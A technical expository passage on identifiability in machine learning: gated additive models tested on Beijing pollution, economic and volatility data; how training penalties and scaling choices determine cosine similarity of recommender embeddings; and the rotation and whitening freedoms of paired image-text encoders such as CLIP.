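Kuskova and colleagues applied both checks to three sets of real data. One set contains hourly measurements from four sites in Beijing, where they expected temperature to modulate the effect of nitrogen dioxide on ozone, as textbook chemistry suggests. They ranked the candidate modulators by the average of $(g-1)^2$, which is zero for a gate that does nothing. Temperature ranked first at all four sites, scoring 2 to 59 times as high as the runner-up. The effective rank was slightly above 4 at each site. They report that the results agreed across seeds but give no figure.

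Kuskova and colleagues also expected wind speed to modulate the relationship between fine particles and total particles up to 10 micrometres. Wind speed never ranked first, while dew point did at three of the four sites. They attribute this failure to the effective rank, which was about 3 or lower. However, nobody knows the true modulator, and dew point is plausible because particles swell in humid air. The simulations with independent modulators also had an effective rank of 3, out of 4, yet recovery was good. The eight Beijing cases cover two questions at four sites in one city, so many other differences between the two questions could explain the contrast in results.

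The second data set covers 265 countries and regions from 1970 to 2023. Kuskova and colleagues predicted that investment would modulate the effect of natural-resource income on economic growth more strongly than trade openness or foreign direct investment would. The model selected investment when trained with one random seed but trade openness with the other, and the slopes of the gates changed sign between seeds. They conclude that this model provides no evidence of a strong, reproducible interaction.

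Kuskova and colleagues describe the support as rich because the effective rank is "4.47 of 4". That is impossible as stated, because they give its upper bound as the number of variables times the number of lags. *BenchScope* (2026) uses the same formula to count the independent signals in AI benchmarks and gives the equivalent bound for a data table, the smaller of its numbers of rows and columns. Sampling error cannot explain the excess, because the bound holds for any sample. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that small samples tend to make the value too low.

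Most likely, 4 is the number of variables (the source plus three candidates), and someone forgot to multiply it by the number of lags. With two lags, the maximum would be 8, and 4.47 would be 56% of it. In the simulations, independent modulators reached 75% of the maximum and perfectly correlated ones reached 39%. The support in the development data may therefore be only moderately varied, which weakens the claim that recovery failed despite rich support.

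For the third data set, Kuskova and colleagues used the daily volatility of eight stock indices, with correlations of up to 0.94. The effective rank was below 2 for all four target indices. They predicted that recovery would be unreliable, and the top modulator was the same across two seeds only 44% of the time. That is probably better than guessing, which would give about 17% if all six remaining indices were candidates, but it is far too low for interpretation.

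Kuskova and colleagues had expected small margins, yet in each run the top modulator scored 1.9 to 5.8 times as high as the runner-up. The penalty on gates may explain this. When two gates can do the same job, using one and leaving the other at 1 often incurs a smaller penalty than using both, so a single run will show a clear winner even if the choice is arbitrary. The margin within one run is therefore a poor measure of certainty.

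Weak interactions could also explain both failures. For the development data, the error was 1.26 with gates and 1.19 without. For volatility, the gates improved the forecast in only one of four cases. For the Beijing data, they improved it in six of eight cases, by 4% to 19%. If gates do not improve prediction, there may be no modulation to find, and different seeds would give different results even if the support were full. A better test of the theory would use real data in which the gates clearly improve the forecast but the modulators are strongly correlated.

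### A rival without gates

In the second comparison, Kuskova and colleagues also trained a model that sums functions of each variable and of each pair of variables. With 100,000 time steps, this model, G-NAVAR and an ordinary neural network all had an error of 0.0106. The additive model found the true interacting pairs in all 15 runs, while G-NAVAR found them in 12. Kuskova and colleagues accept that gates do not improve forecasts, but say that G-NAVAR is the only model in the comparison guaranteed to be identifiable.

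The pairwise model has its own ambiguities. *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2025) points out that $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$ can also be written as $-x_1+x_2+x_1(x_2+2)$. The direct effect of $x_1$ is positive in the first version and negative in the second. A normalisation rule resolves this by requiring each function of one variable to average zero, and each function of two variables to average zero over either variable while the other is held fixed. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ both average zero, only the first version satisfies the rule.

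Park and colleagues cite a proof that the rule makes all the functions unique, provided that two models agree over the full range of input combinations. The rival's guarantee therefore also depends on full support. On three simulated problems, they measured how well trained models ranked the true components above the irrelevant ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Networks with the rule built in scored between 0.94 and 1.00, while two standard designs without it scored between 0.31 and 0.52. On nine real data sets, the learned functions also varied less between training runs with the rule than without it.

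The pairwise model does not distinguish the source from the modulator. G-NAVAR does, but sometimes without any basis in the data. Suppose the base function for nitrogen dioxide is positive everywhere. Dividing it by its mean makes it a valid gate, and multiplying the temperature gate by that mean makes it a valid base function. Temperature is then the source and nitrogen dioxide the modulator, but the predictions are the same. In this case, the researcher has to determine the direction from chemistry or from the list of permitted modulators written down before training. If the base function takes both signs, the swap fails because a gate must be positive.

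## Item embeddings: how the training penalty decides which items look similar

Streaming services and online shops predict what each customer will like from records of what everyone has watched or bought. A common method, *matrix factorisation*, gives every user $u$ a vector $p_u$ and every item $i$ a vector $q_i$. The predicted score is their dot product:

$$\hat x_{ui}=p_u\cdot q_i=\sum_{l=1}^{k}p_{ul}\,q_{il}.$$

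Engineers call these vectors *embeddings* and their $k$ coordinates *latent dimensions*. They train the model to predict scores, but they often also use the item vectors on their own to find similar items. The usual measure of similarity is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and $-1$ if they point in opposite directions.

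Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that these similarities can depend on choices that don't change any predicted score. They work the problem out in detail, but the basic point is older. Stark (2015) made the point for similarity between users in *Top-N recommendations from expressive recommender systems*, and *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) made it for word vectors.

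### A free scale for each dimension

Each term of the dot product is a product of two learned numbers, so each dimension has its own scale freedom. Multiplying coordinate $l$ of every user vector by $d_l$ and dividing coordinate $l$ of every item vector by $d_l$ changes no score. But the cosine between items $i$ and $j$ becomes

$$\cos_{ij}=\frac{\sum_l q_{il}\,q_{jl}/d_l^2}{\sqrt{\sum_l q_{il}^2/d_l^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_l q_{jl}^2/d_l^2}}.$$

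If all the $d_l$ are equal, they cancel. Otherwise, the dimensions with small $d_l$ count for more.

Suppose that 4,950 people watched both of two films, 100 watched only film 1 and 100 watched only film 2. Two-dimensional vectors can reproduce these records exactly. The films have the vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, people who watched both have $(1,0)$, those who watched only film 1 have $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, and those who watched only film 2 have $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$. The table shows what happens when we multiply the second coordinate of both films by a constant and divide the second coordinate of every user by the same constant.

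| Constant | Film 1 | Film 2 | Viewer of film 1 only | Scores of that viewer | Cosine between films | Cosine between the two kinds of one-film viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | (1, 1/3) | (1, −1/3) | (1/2, 3/2) | 1 and 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1/2, 1/2) | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | (1/2, 1/6) | 1 and 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

The films share 98% of their audience, but their embeddings can have any cosine similarity strictly between $-1$ and 1 without changing the predictions. The similarity between users moves in the opposite direction, because user coordinates shrink when film coordinates grow.

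### Penalising the product or the factors

Training usually includes a penalty on large parameters to prevent overfitting. Steck and colleagues compare two penalties. In their model, $X$ is a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. A user's vector is the sum of learned vectors for the items that the user has consumed, so the user vectors are the rows of $XA$. The item vectors are the rows of $B$. Training minimises either

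$$\|X-XAB^\top\|^2+\lambda\|AB^\top\|^2$$

or

$$\|X-XAB^\top\|^2+\lambda\left(\|XA\|^2+\|B\|^2\right),$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of all squared entries and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The upper formula contains $A$ and $B$ only through their product, so it leaves every $d_l$ free. The lower one penalises the two factors separately, so rescaling them changes the loss.

The product penalty is equivalent to training with randomly deleted inputs, and Steck and colleagues cite experiments in which it predicted new data better than separate penalties did. Someone who chooses the penalty that gives the most accurate predictions may therefore end up with item similarities that training doesn't determine.

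Both problems have exact solutions in terms of the singular value decomposition $X=U\Sigma V^\top$. Here $U$ and $V$ have perpendicular columns of length 1, and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ contains the singular values $\sigma_l$, which measure how strongly each pattern occurs in the data. With the product penalty, the best product is

$$AB^\top=V\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{1}{1+\lambda/\sigma_l^2}\right)V^\top,$$

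restricted to the $k$ largest singular values. Nothing in the loss determines how to divide the diagonal matrix between $A$ and $B$.

Suppose the model has as many dimensions as items, so that $V$ is square. If the whole diagonal matrix goes into $A$, then $B=V$. The rows of $V$ are perpendicular to each other, so every item is similar only to itself, as in the middle row of the film table. If the diagonal matrix goes into $B$ instead, then $A=V$, and the cosines between users are exactly those of their raw viewing records.

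When $B=V$, all item vectors have length 1, so ranking items for a user by cosine gives the same order as ranking them by dot product. An engineer who tested these rankings would find nothing wrong, even though the cosine between any two different items is zero.

### How separate penalties set the scale

For one dimension, let $a^2$ be the sum of the squared user coordinates and $b^2$ the sum of the squared item coordinates. Multiplying the user coordinates by $c$ and dividing the item coordinates by $c$ changes their part of the penalty to

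$$\lambda\left(c^2a^2+\frac{b^2}{c^2}\right).$$

The slope with respect to $c^2$ is zero when $c^2=b/a$. Both terms in the bracket then equal $ab$, so the two factors are equal in size when the penalty is smallest. All the vectors can still be rotated together, but this doesn't affect cosines. Penalising users more heavily than items wouldn't affect cosines either, because it would scale $c$ by the same factor in every dimension.

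In the film example with constant 1, the squared user coordinates sum to 5,000 in the first dimension and 50 in the second. The squared film coordinates sum to 2 in both. Balancing therefore multiplies the films' first coordinates by about 7.07 and their second coordinates by about 2.24. The cosine between the films is then $(50-5)/(50+5)\approx0.82$.

This answer is unique, but it depends on the penalty. The calculation assumed a very small $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ also shrinks the predictions, lowering the singular values from 100 and 10 to $100-\lambda$ and $10-\lambda$. The cosine is then $90/(110-2\lambda)$, which is 0.90 for $\lambda=5$. At $\lambda=10$, the second dimension disappears and the cosine reaches 1. People usually choose $\lambda$ to improve predictions, but their choice also affects how similar the films look.

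Stark points out that two penalties can each give a unique answer, and the two answers can differ. In the film example, this happens if we penalise $\|A\|^2$ instead of $\|XA\|^2$. When the penalty is very weak, both penalties lead to models that reproduce the viewing records almost perfectly, but the cosine is close to 0 in one model and 0.82 in the other. Steck and colleagues leave open whether separate penalties give the best similarities in practice.

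Researchers who build word vectors from a singular value decomposition have long tuned this choice by multiplying each dimension by $\sigma_l^p$ and adjusting the exponent $p$. *Matrix Factorization using Window Sampling and Negative Sampling for Improved Word Representations* (2016) describes the best value as highly task-dependent and uses 0.5. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) gives 0 and 0.5 as the usual choices. For the two films, $p=0$ gives a cosine of 0, $p=0.5$ gives 0.82, and $p=1$ gives 0.98, which is also the cosine between the films' columns in the raw records.

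### Five clusters, five different pictures

To see the effect in models with fewer dimensions than items, Steck and colleagues simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items. They assigned the items at random to five clusters and made some items in each cluster far more popular than others. Each user picked items according to random preferences among the clusters. They trained models with 50 dimensions on this data, using $\lambda=10{,}000$ for the product penalty and $\lambda=100$ for the separate penalties.

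Steck and colleagues plotted the true clusters next to four tables of item cosines. Three tables came from the product penalty with different scalings, and one came from the separate penalties. They describe the results as vastly different, even though they avoided extreme scalings.

The three tables from the product penalty are the clearest evidence because the models behind them make identical predictions. The fourth table comes from a model with a different loss, so its predictions may differ too. Steck and colleagues don't score how well each table recovers the clusters, so the simulation shows that the scaling matters but not which scaling to use.

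### Without separate penalties, the starting values matter

Training has to end at some scale even when the loss doesn't favour one. To see which, consider *gradient flow*, an idealised form of training that moves the parameters down the slope of the loss in infinitely small steps. If the loss is a function $L(ab)$ of a product, then

$$\frac{da}{dt}=-L'(ab)\,b,\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=-L'(ab)\,a,$$

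and therefore

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(a^2-b^2\right)=-2L'(ab)\,ab+2L'(ab)\,ab=0.$$

The difference $a^2-b^2$ keeps its starting value throughout training. If the correct product is 2, the starting values decide which pair training reaches:

| Start $(a,b)$ | $a^2-b^2$ | End $(a,b)$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.73, 0) | 3 | (2, 1) |
| (0.01, 0.01) | 0 | (1.41, 1.41) |
| (0, 1.73) | −3 | (1, 2) |

Zhao and colleagues give the corresponding result for matrices. In the model of Steck and colleagues with the product penalty, gradient flow conserves every entry of $A^\top A-B^\top B$. If $A$ and $B$ start with tiny values, this difference stays close to zero, so they end up balanced.

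The cosine between the two films also depends on how the model is written. With tiny starting values and no penalty, gradient flow on $A$ and $B$ gives a cosine near 0. If each user instead has their own trainable vector, training balances the user vectors against the item vectors, and the cosine is about 0.82. Both models fit the records perfectly.

Actual training takes finite steps and usually computes each step from a random sample of the data. Zhao and colleagues survey results showing that large steps and sampling noise both push the factors towards balance. A separate penalty $\lambda(a^2+b^2)$ also pushes them towards balance, because it makes $a^2-b^2$ shrink in proportion to $e^{-4\lambda t}$. But if the penalty is weak and training is short, much of the initial imbalance can remain.

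### A defence of cosine similarity

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the result of Steck and colleagues but argues that the problem comes from measuring angles between vectors trained with a loss that doesn't constrain those angles, rather than from cosine similarity itself. Scaling each vector to length 1 after training doesn't help, since cosine similarity already ignores length. Bouhsine instead recommends requiring every item vector to have length 1 during training.

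The two papers disagree less than the title of the reply suggests. Steck and colleagues also write that cosine similarity is not the underlying cause, and they list training on cosine similarity among their remedies.

Bouhsine's main claim is that with unit-length items, no rescaling of the dimensions is possible. The proof supposes that some rescaling preserves the length of every item vector $b_j$. Subtracting the old squared length from the new one gives

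$$\sum_{l=1}^{k}\left(\frac{1}{d_l^2}-1\right)b_{jl}^2=0\quad\text{for every item }j.$$

Bouhsine's conclusion that every item must have a zero coordinate wherever $d_l\neq1$ doesn't follow, because positive and negative terms can cancel. For example, the items $(0.6,0.8)$ and $(0.6,-0.8)$ have length 1 and a cosine of $-0.28$. Multiplying their first coordinates by $4/3$ and their second by $3/4$ gives $(0.8,0.6)$ and $(0.8,-0.6)$, which also have length 1 but a cosine of $+0.28$. Dividing the user vectors' coordinates by the same factors leaves the predictions unchanged.

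The claim is still true for most realistic data. Each item gives one linear equation for the $k$ unknowns $1/d_l^2$, and $k$ independent equations force them all to equal 1. The two items above give the same equation, but adding a third item, $(1,0)$, would force both unknowns to equal 1. With thousands of items and a few dozen dimensions, there are almost always enough independent equations to rule out such rescalings, though they don't rule out every other matrix that could act on the vectors.

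But requiring unit length also restricts which scores the model can represent. For the simulated data above, it would impose 1,000 conditions, one per item, to remove 50 free constants. If every user's score for one film is twice their score for another, the first film's vector has to be twice as long (assuming the user vectors span all the dimensions), so a model with unit-length items cannot represent these scores. Normalising every row of a connection matrix was similarly restrictive, because it assumed that all agents receive equal input.

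### The cost of unit length

Feng and Watanabe (2026), in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, measured the effect of fixing vector lengths. They trained LightGCN, a recommender that combines the embeddings of connected users and items, on about a million MovieLens film ratings. They scored its top 20 recommendations with a measure that gives more credit for relevant films the higher they are ranked.

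With one setting of the loss, plain dot products scored 5.35. Fixing the lengths of the items but not of the users, which is the constraint in Bouhsine's proof, barely lowered the score, to 5.33. Fixing the lengths of the users as well, which gives cosine similarity, lowered it by 14%, to 4.61. With another setting, cosine similarity did about as well as the alternatives. On a smaller MovieLens data set, fixing the lengths of the users and leaving those of the items free usually worked best, so the lengths of items may matter more there.

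When Feng and Watanabe compared models' sentence-similarity scores with human ratings, by contrast, vector length evidently added little. The rank correlation was 0.788 with cosine similarity and 0.784 with dot products for one model, and 0.749 and 0.750 for another.

*Unifying Graph Convolution and Contrastive Learning in Collaborative Filtering* (2024) reports that a recommender worked best when trained with cosine similarity but used with dot products. The paper's explanation is that a vector's length reflects popularity, which is surprising at first because a loss based on cosines doesn't depend on length.

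Training dynamics probably explain it. Changing a vector's length doesn't change such a loss, so the gradient is always perpendicular to the vector. Under gradient flow, the length would never change. But a finite step at a right angle makes the vector slightly longer, and popular items' vectors are likely to receive more or larger steps. Length can then help with ranking, though it also depends on the step size and on how long training lasts.

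### Rescaling vectors after training

Many people use embeddings somebody else has trained, so they can only choose a scale afterwards. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) tested how much this choice affects research on social bias. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses cosines to check, for example, whether European-American names lie closer to pleasant words than African-American names do. Ono and colleagues applied ten such tests to seven models, before and after *whitening* the vectors. Whitening subtracts their average and rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction.

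More than 30% of the 70 results gained or lost statistical significance. Some effects grew and others shrank. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the average cosine between randomly chosen vectors was 0.997 before whitening, so almost any two vectors looked similar.

Ono and colleagues regard the whitened results as better calibrated, partly because whitening improved agreement with standard similarity benchmarks for the models whose vectors had varied most unevenly. But equal variation in every direction is also a convention, and the two films looked unrelated because both dimensions had equal weight. Part of the change may also come from subtracting the average, which isn't a rescaling. A study of bias could report results under several scalings and rely on those that hold in all of them.

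*Fusion Embedding* (2026) subtracted the average from a fixed set of text embeddings and divided each dimension by its standard deviation, then trained an audio model to match the rescaled embeddings. In a test on about 4,000 clips, the share of searches with the right match among the top ten rose from 47.5% to 59.0%. When the text model received its input in its native format, the gain was smaller, from 59.3% to 62.6%. The new scale therefore worked better than the original for this task, but it isn't necessarily correct for others.

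Fixing the scale can also make vectors comparable between training runs. In *Orthogonal Low Rank Embedding Stabilization*, Zielnicki and Hsiao (2025) studied a recommender at Netflix trained on data from different periods. The average cosine between an item's vectors from periods two weeks apart was 0.042. They rewrote each model in the balanced form, with the square root of each singular value on either side, and then rotated one set of item vectors to match the other. This raised the average to 0.82 without changing any of either model's scores. Arbitrary rotations probably caused most of the original mismatch, since unequal scales alone would rarely bring the average so close to zero.

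Comparing predictions avoids the choice of scale. Steck and colleagues suggest computing cosines from the predicted table $XAB^\top$, which is the same for all equivalent models. For the two films, this cosine is 0.98 if the model reproduces the records exactly. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) similarly compares word models by how often they predict that two words will occur together.

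### When shared viewers do not mean shared taste

Even a similarity that depends only on the data can be misleading. *Do Similarity Measures Measure Similarity?* (Favier, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical service with 100 equally popular films. Half the users watch any given film with probability 0.01 and the other half with probability 0.20, and each user chooses each film independently of the others. Taste doesn't link any of the films, but any two share 1.82 times as many viewers as expected by chance, because someone who has watched one film is probably a heavy user.

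To measure this effect in real data, Favier and colleagues fitted a model in which users differ only in how active they are. Being more active multiplies a user's odds of consuming each item by the same factor. They fitted the model to each item's popularity and the number of items each user consumed, without using data on which items occurred together. They then compared its predictions for pairs of items with those of a model that treats items as independent.

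| Data | Share of the independence model's error that activity removes |
|---|---|
| MovieLens, 1 million ratings | 81% |
| MovieLens, 20 million ratings | 73% |
| Amazon books | 50% |
| Last.fm music | 0% |

The Last.fm data list only the top 50 artists for each user, so recorded activity hardly varies and cannot explain anything.

Activity explains how much a typical pair overlaps, but is much worse at explaining which pairs stand out. On the smaller MovieLens data set, the rank correlation between observed and predicted overlap, relative to chance, was only 0.31. A film's most unusual neighbours may therefore still reflect shared taste, although the 0.98 for the two films could come entirely from people who watch almost everything.

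## Paired encoders: freedom by a whole matrix

A recommender stores one vector for each item. Image-text models such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, instead train two neural networks called *encoders*. One turns any image $u$ into a vector $f(u)$, and the other turns any text $v$ into a vector $g(v)$ with the same number of coordinates, $d$. The score of the pair is the inner product

$$F(u,v)=f(u)\cdot g(v)=\sum_{k=1}^{d}f_k(u)\,g_k(v),$$

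which is a sum of $d$ products of learned functions. Training raises the scores of images with their own captions and lowers the scores of mismatched pairs.

*Low-Interaction-Rank Learning* (Zhao and Li, 2026) studies ten families of models with this form, including search systems that match queries to documents. In the last section, each coordinate of the item embeddings could be rescaled independently. The full freedom is much larger, because a change can also mix the coordinates.

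### Mixing coordinates without changing a score

Take any invertible $d\times d$ matrix $A$. Replace $f$ with $Af$ and $g$ with $A^{-\top}g$, where $A^{-\top}$ is the inverse of the transpose of $A$. The score stays the same:

$$(Af)^\top(A^{-\top}g)=f^\top A^\top A^{-\top}g=f^\top g.$$

If $d=1$, the matrix $A$ is the constant $c$ from the first example. In general, $A$ has $d^2$ entries that can vary independently, so a model with 512 coordinates has 262,144 free dimensions.

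For a small example, suppose the first of two coordinates measures how strongly an image shows an animal, and the second how strongly it shows the outdoors. Take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^{-\top}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This adds each image's second coordinate to its first, and subtracts each text's first coordinate from its second.

| Input | Original vector | Altered vector |
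|---|---|---|
| Image of a dog on a sofa | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Image of a car on a road | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Image of a dog in a field | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Text "an animal" | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Text "outdoors" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

All six scores are the same in both versions. For example, the car's score with "an animal" is $0\cdot1+2\cdot0=0$ originally and $2\cdot1+2\cdot(-1)=0$ afterwards. But the altered first coordinate is 2 for both the dog on the sofa and the car, so it no longer indicates an animal. Stretching the coordinates could not have made these two values equal, because the car's zero would have stayed zero.

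There are no further freedoms if the vectors span all $d$ dimensions. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* by picking $d$ texts with linearly independent vectors. An image's scores with those texts give $d$ linear equations, which determine its vector. Let the columns of $G$ and $\tilde G$ be two models' vectors for these texts. If the models give equal scores, then $G^\top f=\tilde G^\top\tilde f$, so $\tilde f=\tilde G^{-\top}G^\top f$ for every image, and one fixed matrix maps the first model's image vectors to the second's. This is the separation argument with $d$ reference texts instead of one reference value $y_0$.

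### The interaction spectrum

The singular value decomposition from the last section also applies to a table of scores with a row for every image and a column for every text:

$$F(u,v)=\sum_k\sigma_k\,a_k(u)\,b_k(v).$$

Each term is a function of the image times a function of the text. The functions $a_k$ have a mean square of 1, and the product of any two different ones averages zero. The same is true of the $b_k$. Zhao and Li call these functions *interaction modes* and the strengths $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ the *interaction spectrum*. The spectrum depends only on the scores and the frequencies of the inputs, so it is invariant for a given data distribution.

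The values $\sigma_k$ can be computed without building the table. Let $\Sigma_f$ be the $d\times d$ matrix of average products of image coordinates, and let $\Sigma_g$ be the same matrix for texts. The eigenvalues of $\Sigma_f\Sigma_g$ are the squares $\sigma_k^2$. Changing the encoders by $A$ turns this product into $A\Sigma_f\Sigma_gA^{-1}$, which has the same eigenvalues. If the three images above are equally common, and so are the two texts, both versions give eigenvalues of $3/2$ and $2/3$.

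### What each normalisation leaves free

Common normalisations remove very different amounts of the freedom.

| Rule for both encoders | Remaining freedom | Free dimensions for $d=512$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any invertible matrix | 262,144 |
| Every vector has length 1 | Rotations and reflections | 130,816 |
| No negative coordinates | Reordering and positive rescaling | 512 |
| Whitening | Reordering and signs | 0 |

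CLIP uses the length rule, so its scores are cosines. Each vector $f$ gives one linear equation, $f^\top A^\top Af=1$, as the unit-length items did in the last section, but the unknowns are now the $d(d+1)/2$ different entries of $A^\top A$. With 512 coordinates, it takes at least 131,328 sufficiently different vectors to force $A^\top A=I$, and large image collections contain far more. $A$ can then only be a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Since rotations mix coordinates, Zhao and Li conclude that a single coordinate of a CLIP vector has no intrinsic meaning. CLIP also converts the scores into probabilities during training, but it does this after taking the inner product, so the vectors can still be rotated freely.

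A ban on negative coordinates would exclude the altered vectors in the example, because "an animal" became $(1,-1)$. If the vectors are varied enough, neither $A$ nor $A^{-\top}$ can have negative entries, so $A$ can only reorder the coordinates and rescale them by positive factors. Zhao and Li also require *separability* to guarantee that the encoders are unique up to these changes. This means that each coordinate has at least one input for which all the other coordinates are zero. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, prove a similar result for image models, assuming that every underlying class has an image that belongs to no other class. In their experiments, about 90% of the coordinates were zero for a typical image. On a set of 100 image classes, the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the vectors rose from 68.7% to 69.4%.

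Under this rule, the model can't match true scores that are negative, because the inner product of two vectors without negative coordinates can't be negative. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem because their model approximates a table of co-occurrence probabilities, which are all at least zero.

### Whitening and ties in the spectrum

Whitening in the last section made vectors vary equally in every direction. Zhao and Li impose this only on the texts, without subtracting an average: $\Sigma_g$ must be the identity matrix. For the images, $\Sigma_f$ must be diagonal, with its entries in decreasing order. Suppose that $\sigma_1>\sigma_2>\dots>\sigma_d>\sigma_{d+1}$. They prove that every best-fitting model that obeys the rule then has

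$$f_k=\pm\sigma_k a_k,\qquad g_k=\pm b_k,$$

with the same sign in both. Each coordinate is one interaction mode, and sorting by strength settles the order.

The requirement on $\Sigma_g$ leaves only rotations and reflections. Now rotate two uncorrelated image coordinates with mean squares $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ by an angle $\theta$. The average product of the new coordinates is

$$(\lambda_2-\lambda_1)\sin\theta\cos\theta,$$

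which has to be zero. If $\lambda_1\neq\lambda_2$, only multiples of 90° are possible, and these merely swap the coordinates or flip their signs. If $\lambda_1=\lambda_2$, every angle is possible and nothing singles out one pair of axes. The condition $\sigma_d>\sigma_{d+1}$ has a different purpose. Without it, there would be several equally good ways to approximate the scores with $d$ coordinates.

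The extreme case is a function that equals 1 when its two inputs are identical and 0 otherwise. With $N$ equally common inputs, all $N$ singular values are equal, so no modes are preferred. A model with $d$ coordinates fits this function badly, with a relative squared error of $1-d/N$.

Anyone can whiten a model after training, without changing its scores:

1. Compute $\Sigma_f$ and $\Sigma_g$ from a sample of images and texts.
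2. Multiply the text vectors by $\Sigma_g^{-1/2}$ and the image vectors by $\Sigma_g^{1/2}$.
3. Rotate both sets of vectors so that the new $\Sigma_f$ is diagonal, with the largest entry first.

Zhang, Wang and Wang (2023) proved a close precursor of this theorem in *Identifiable Contrastive Learning with Automatic Feature Importance Discovery*. They placed a learned diagonal matrix $S$ between two encoders with uncorrelated coordinates, so that the score is $f^\top Sg$, and showed that the coordinates are unique up to sign if the singular values differ. They also extended the result to models like CLIP. As a check, they factorised a random 5,000 × 3,000 table. Ten solutions of the usual two-factor form were 101.8 apart on average, while ten solutions with $S$ were identical. They keep the strengths $\sigma_k$ in $S$, whereas Zhao and Li put them in $f$. This choice is a convention, but it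 affects the cosine between two images, just as the choice of exponent affected the cosine between the two films.

### Small gaps need more data

A finite sample gives only an estimate of $\Sigma_f$ and $\Sigma_g$, with an error $r$ that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ examples. For a small angle, the average product above is about $(\lambda_2-\lambda_1)\,\theta$. An error of $r$ can therefore turn the axes by about $r/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two mean squares. Zhao and Li derive the corresponding sample size:

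$$n\gtrsim\frac{B^4\log(d/\delta)}{\Delta^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Up to a constant factor, this many examples are enough to recover the modes to within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. $B$ is the maximum length of a vector, and $\Delta$ is now the smallest gap between successive values of $\sigma_k^2$. Halving this gap quadruples the number of examples needed.

In tests of the formula on simulated data with a gap of 0.9, increasing the sample from 200 to 12,800 reduced the error from 0.198 to 0.024, close to the predicted factor of 8. With 3,200 examples, shrinking the gap from 0.900 to 0.230 raised the error from 0.043 to 0.246. The gap shrank by a factor of 3.9 while the error grew by a factor of 5.7, somewhat more than the formula predicts. When two singular values nearly coincide, their coordinates mix, but the plane they span remains well determined.

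### Experiments with known modes

Zhao and Li fitted a simulated function with known modes under seven normalisations, using four random seeds for each. The table shows five of the normalisations. An alignment of 1 means the learned coordinates match the true modes.

| Rule | Squared error of fit | Alignment of $f$ and $g$ | Distance between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0004 | 0.605, 0.619 | 0.326 |
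| Length 1 | 0.0568 | 0.529, 0.550 | 0.212 |
| No negative coordinates | 4.251 | 0.576, 0.446 | 0.280 |
| Whitening as a penalty | 0.0169 | 0.651, 0.549 | 0.348 |
| Exact whitening | 0.0004 | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.000 |

Banning negative coordinates gives a poor fit because the true function takes negative values. The penalty's failure is more surprising, because a whitened version of the best model has a penalty of zero and fits as well as any other. No penalty, however strong, should therefore require a worse fit. Most likely, training stopped before it reached that solution.

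The second test used DeepONets, which learn to solve differential equations and similar problems. One encoder receives a whole function, such as the initial temperature along a rod, and the other receives a position. The inner product of their outputs predicts the answer at that position, such as the temperature there at a later time. Mathematicians know the exact modes for this heat problem and for integration. Zhao and Li trained models with 32 coordinates from five seeds. Only three to eight dimensions carried a signal, so they discarded the rest before whitening, which would otherwise have involved dividing by almost zero.

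| Problem and training rule | Alignment before | Alignment after | Seed distance before | Seed distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, no rule | 0.632 | 0.915 | 0.442 | 0.039 |
| Heat, length 1 | 0.529 | 0.799 | 0.313 | 0.007 |
| Heat, whitening penalty | 0.517 | 0.780 | 0.479 | 0.140 |
| Integration, no rule | 0.582 | 0.940 | 0.282 | 0.064 |
| Integration, length 1 | 0.576 | 0.823 | 0.245 | 0.011 |
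| Integration, whitening penalty | 0.587 | 0.837 | 0.414 | 0.018 |

The heat models with vectors of length 1 agreed almost perfectly with one another after whitening, but their coordinates were further from the truth than those of the unconstrained models. Whitening finds the modes of the function a model has learned, so if a constraint distorts that function in the same way in every run, every run will give the same wrong modes.

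Zhao and Li also report that the whitening penalty reduced prediction errors. On unfamiliar inputs to the heat problem, the error fell from 0.038 to 0.016. The penalty must therefore have changed the learned functions and not just their coordinates. However, the whitened coordinates were less accurate in the models with the penalty than in those without it.

### One rotation between separately trained models

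Two CLIP models with identical scores should differ only by a rotation or reflection. Gupta and colleagues give a reason to expect similar scores even from models trained on different data. The best possible score is the logarithm of how much more often an image and a text occur together than they would by chance, plus a constant. Filtering the images and texts independently of each other changes this score by at most a constant.

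They compared OpenAI's CLIP with a CLIP trained on the public LAION data and with two models of different designs, SigLIP and FLAVA. Using photographs of pets, they fitted the rotation that best maps one model's image vectors to the other's, a problem with an exact solution. The rotation raised the average cosine between the two models' vectors for the same photograph from near zero to between 0.8 and 0.9. It also brought their text vectors close together, although it was fitted without any text. Photographs from 10 to 15 classes were enough to fit the rotation.

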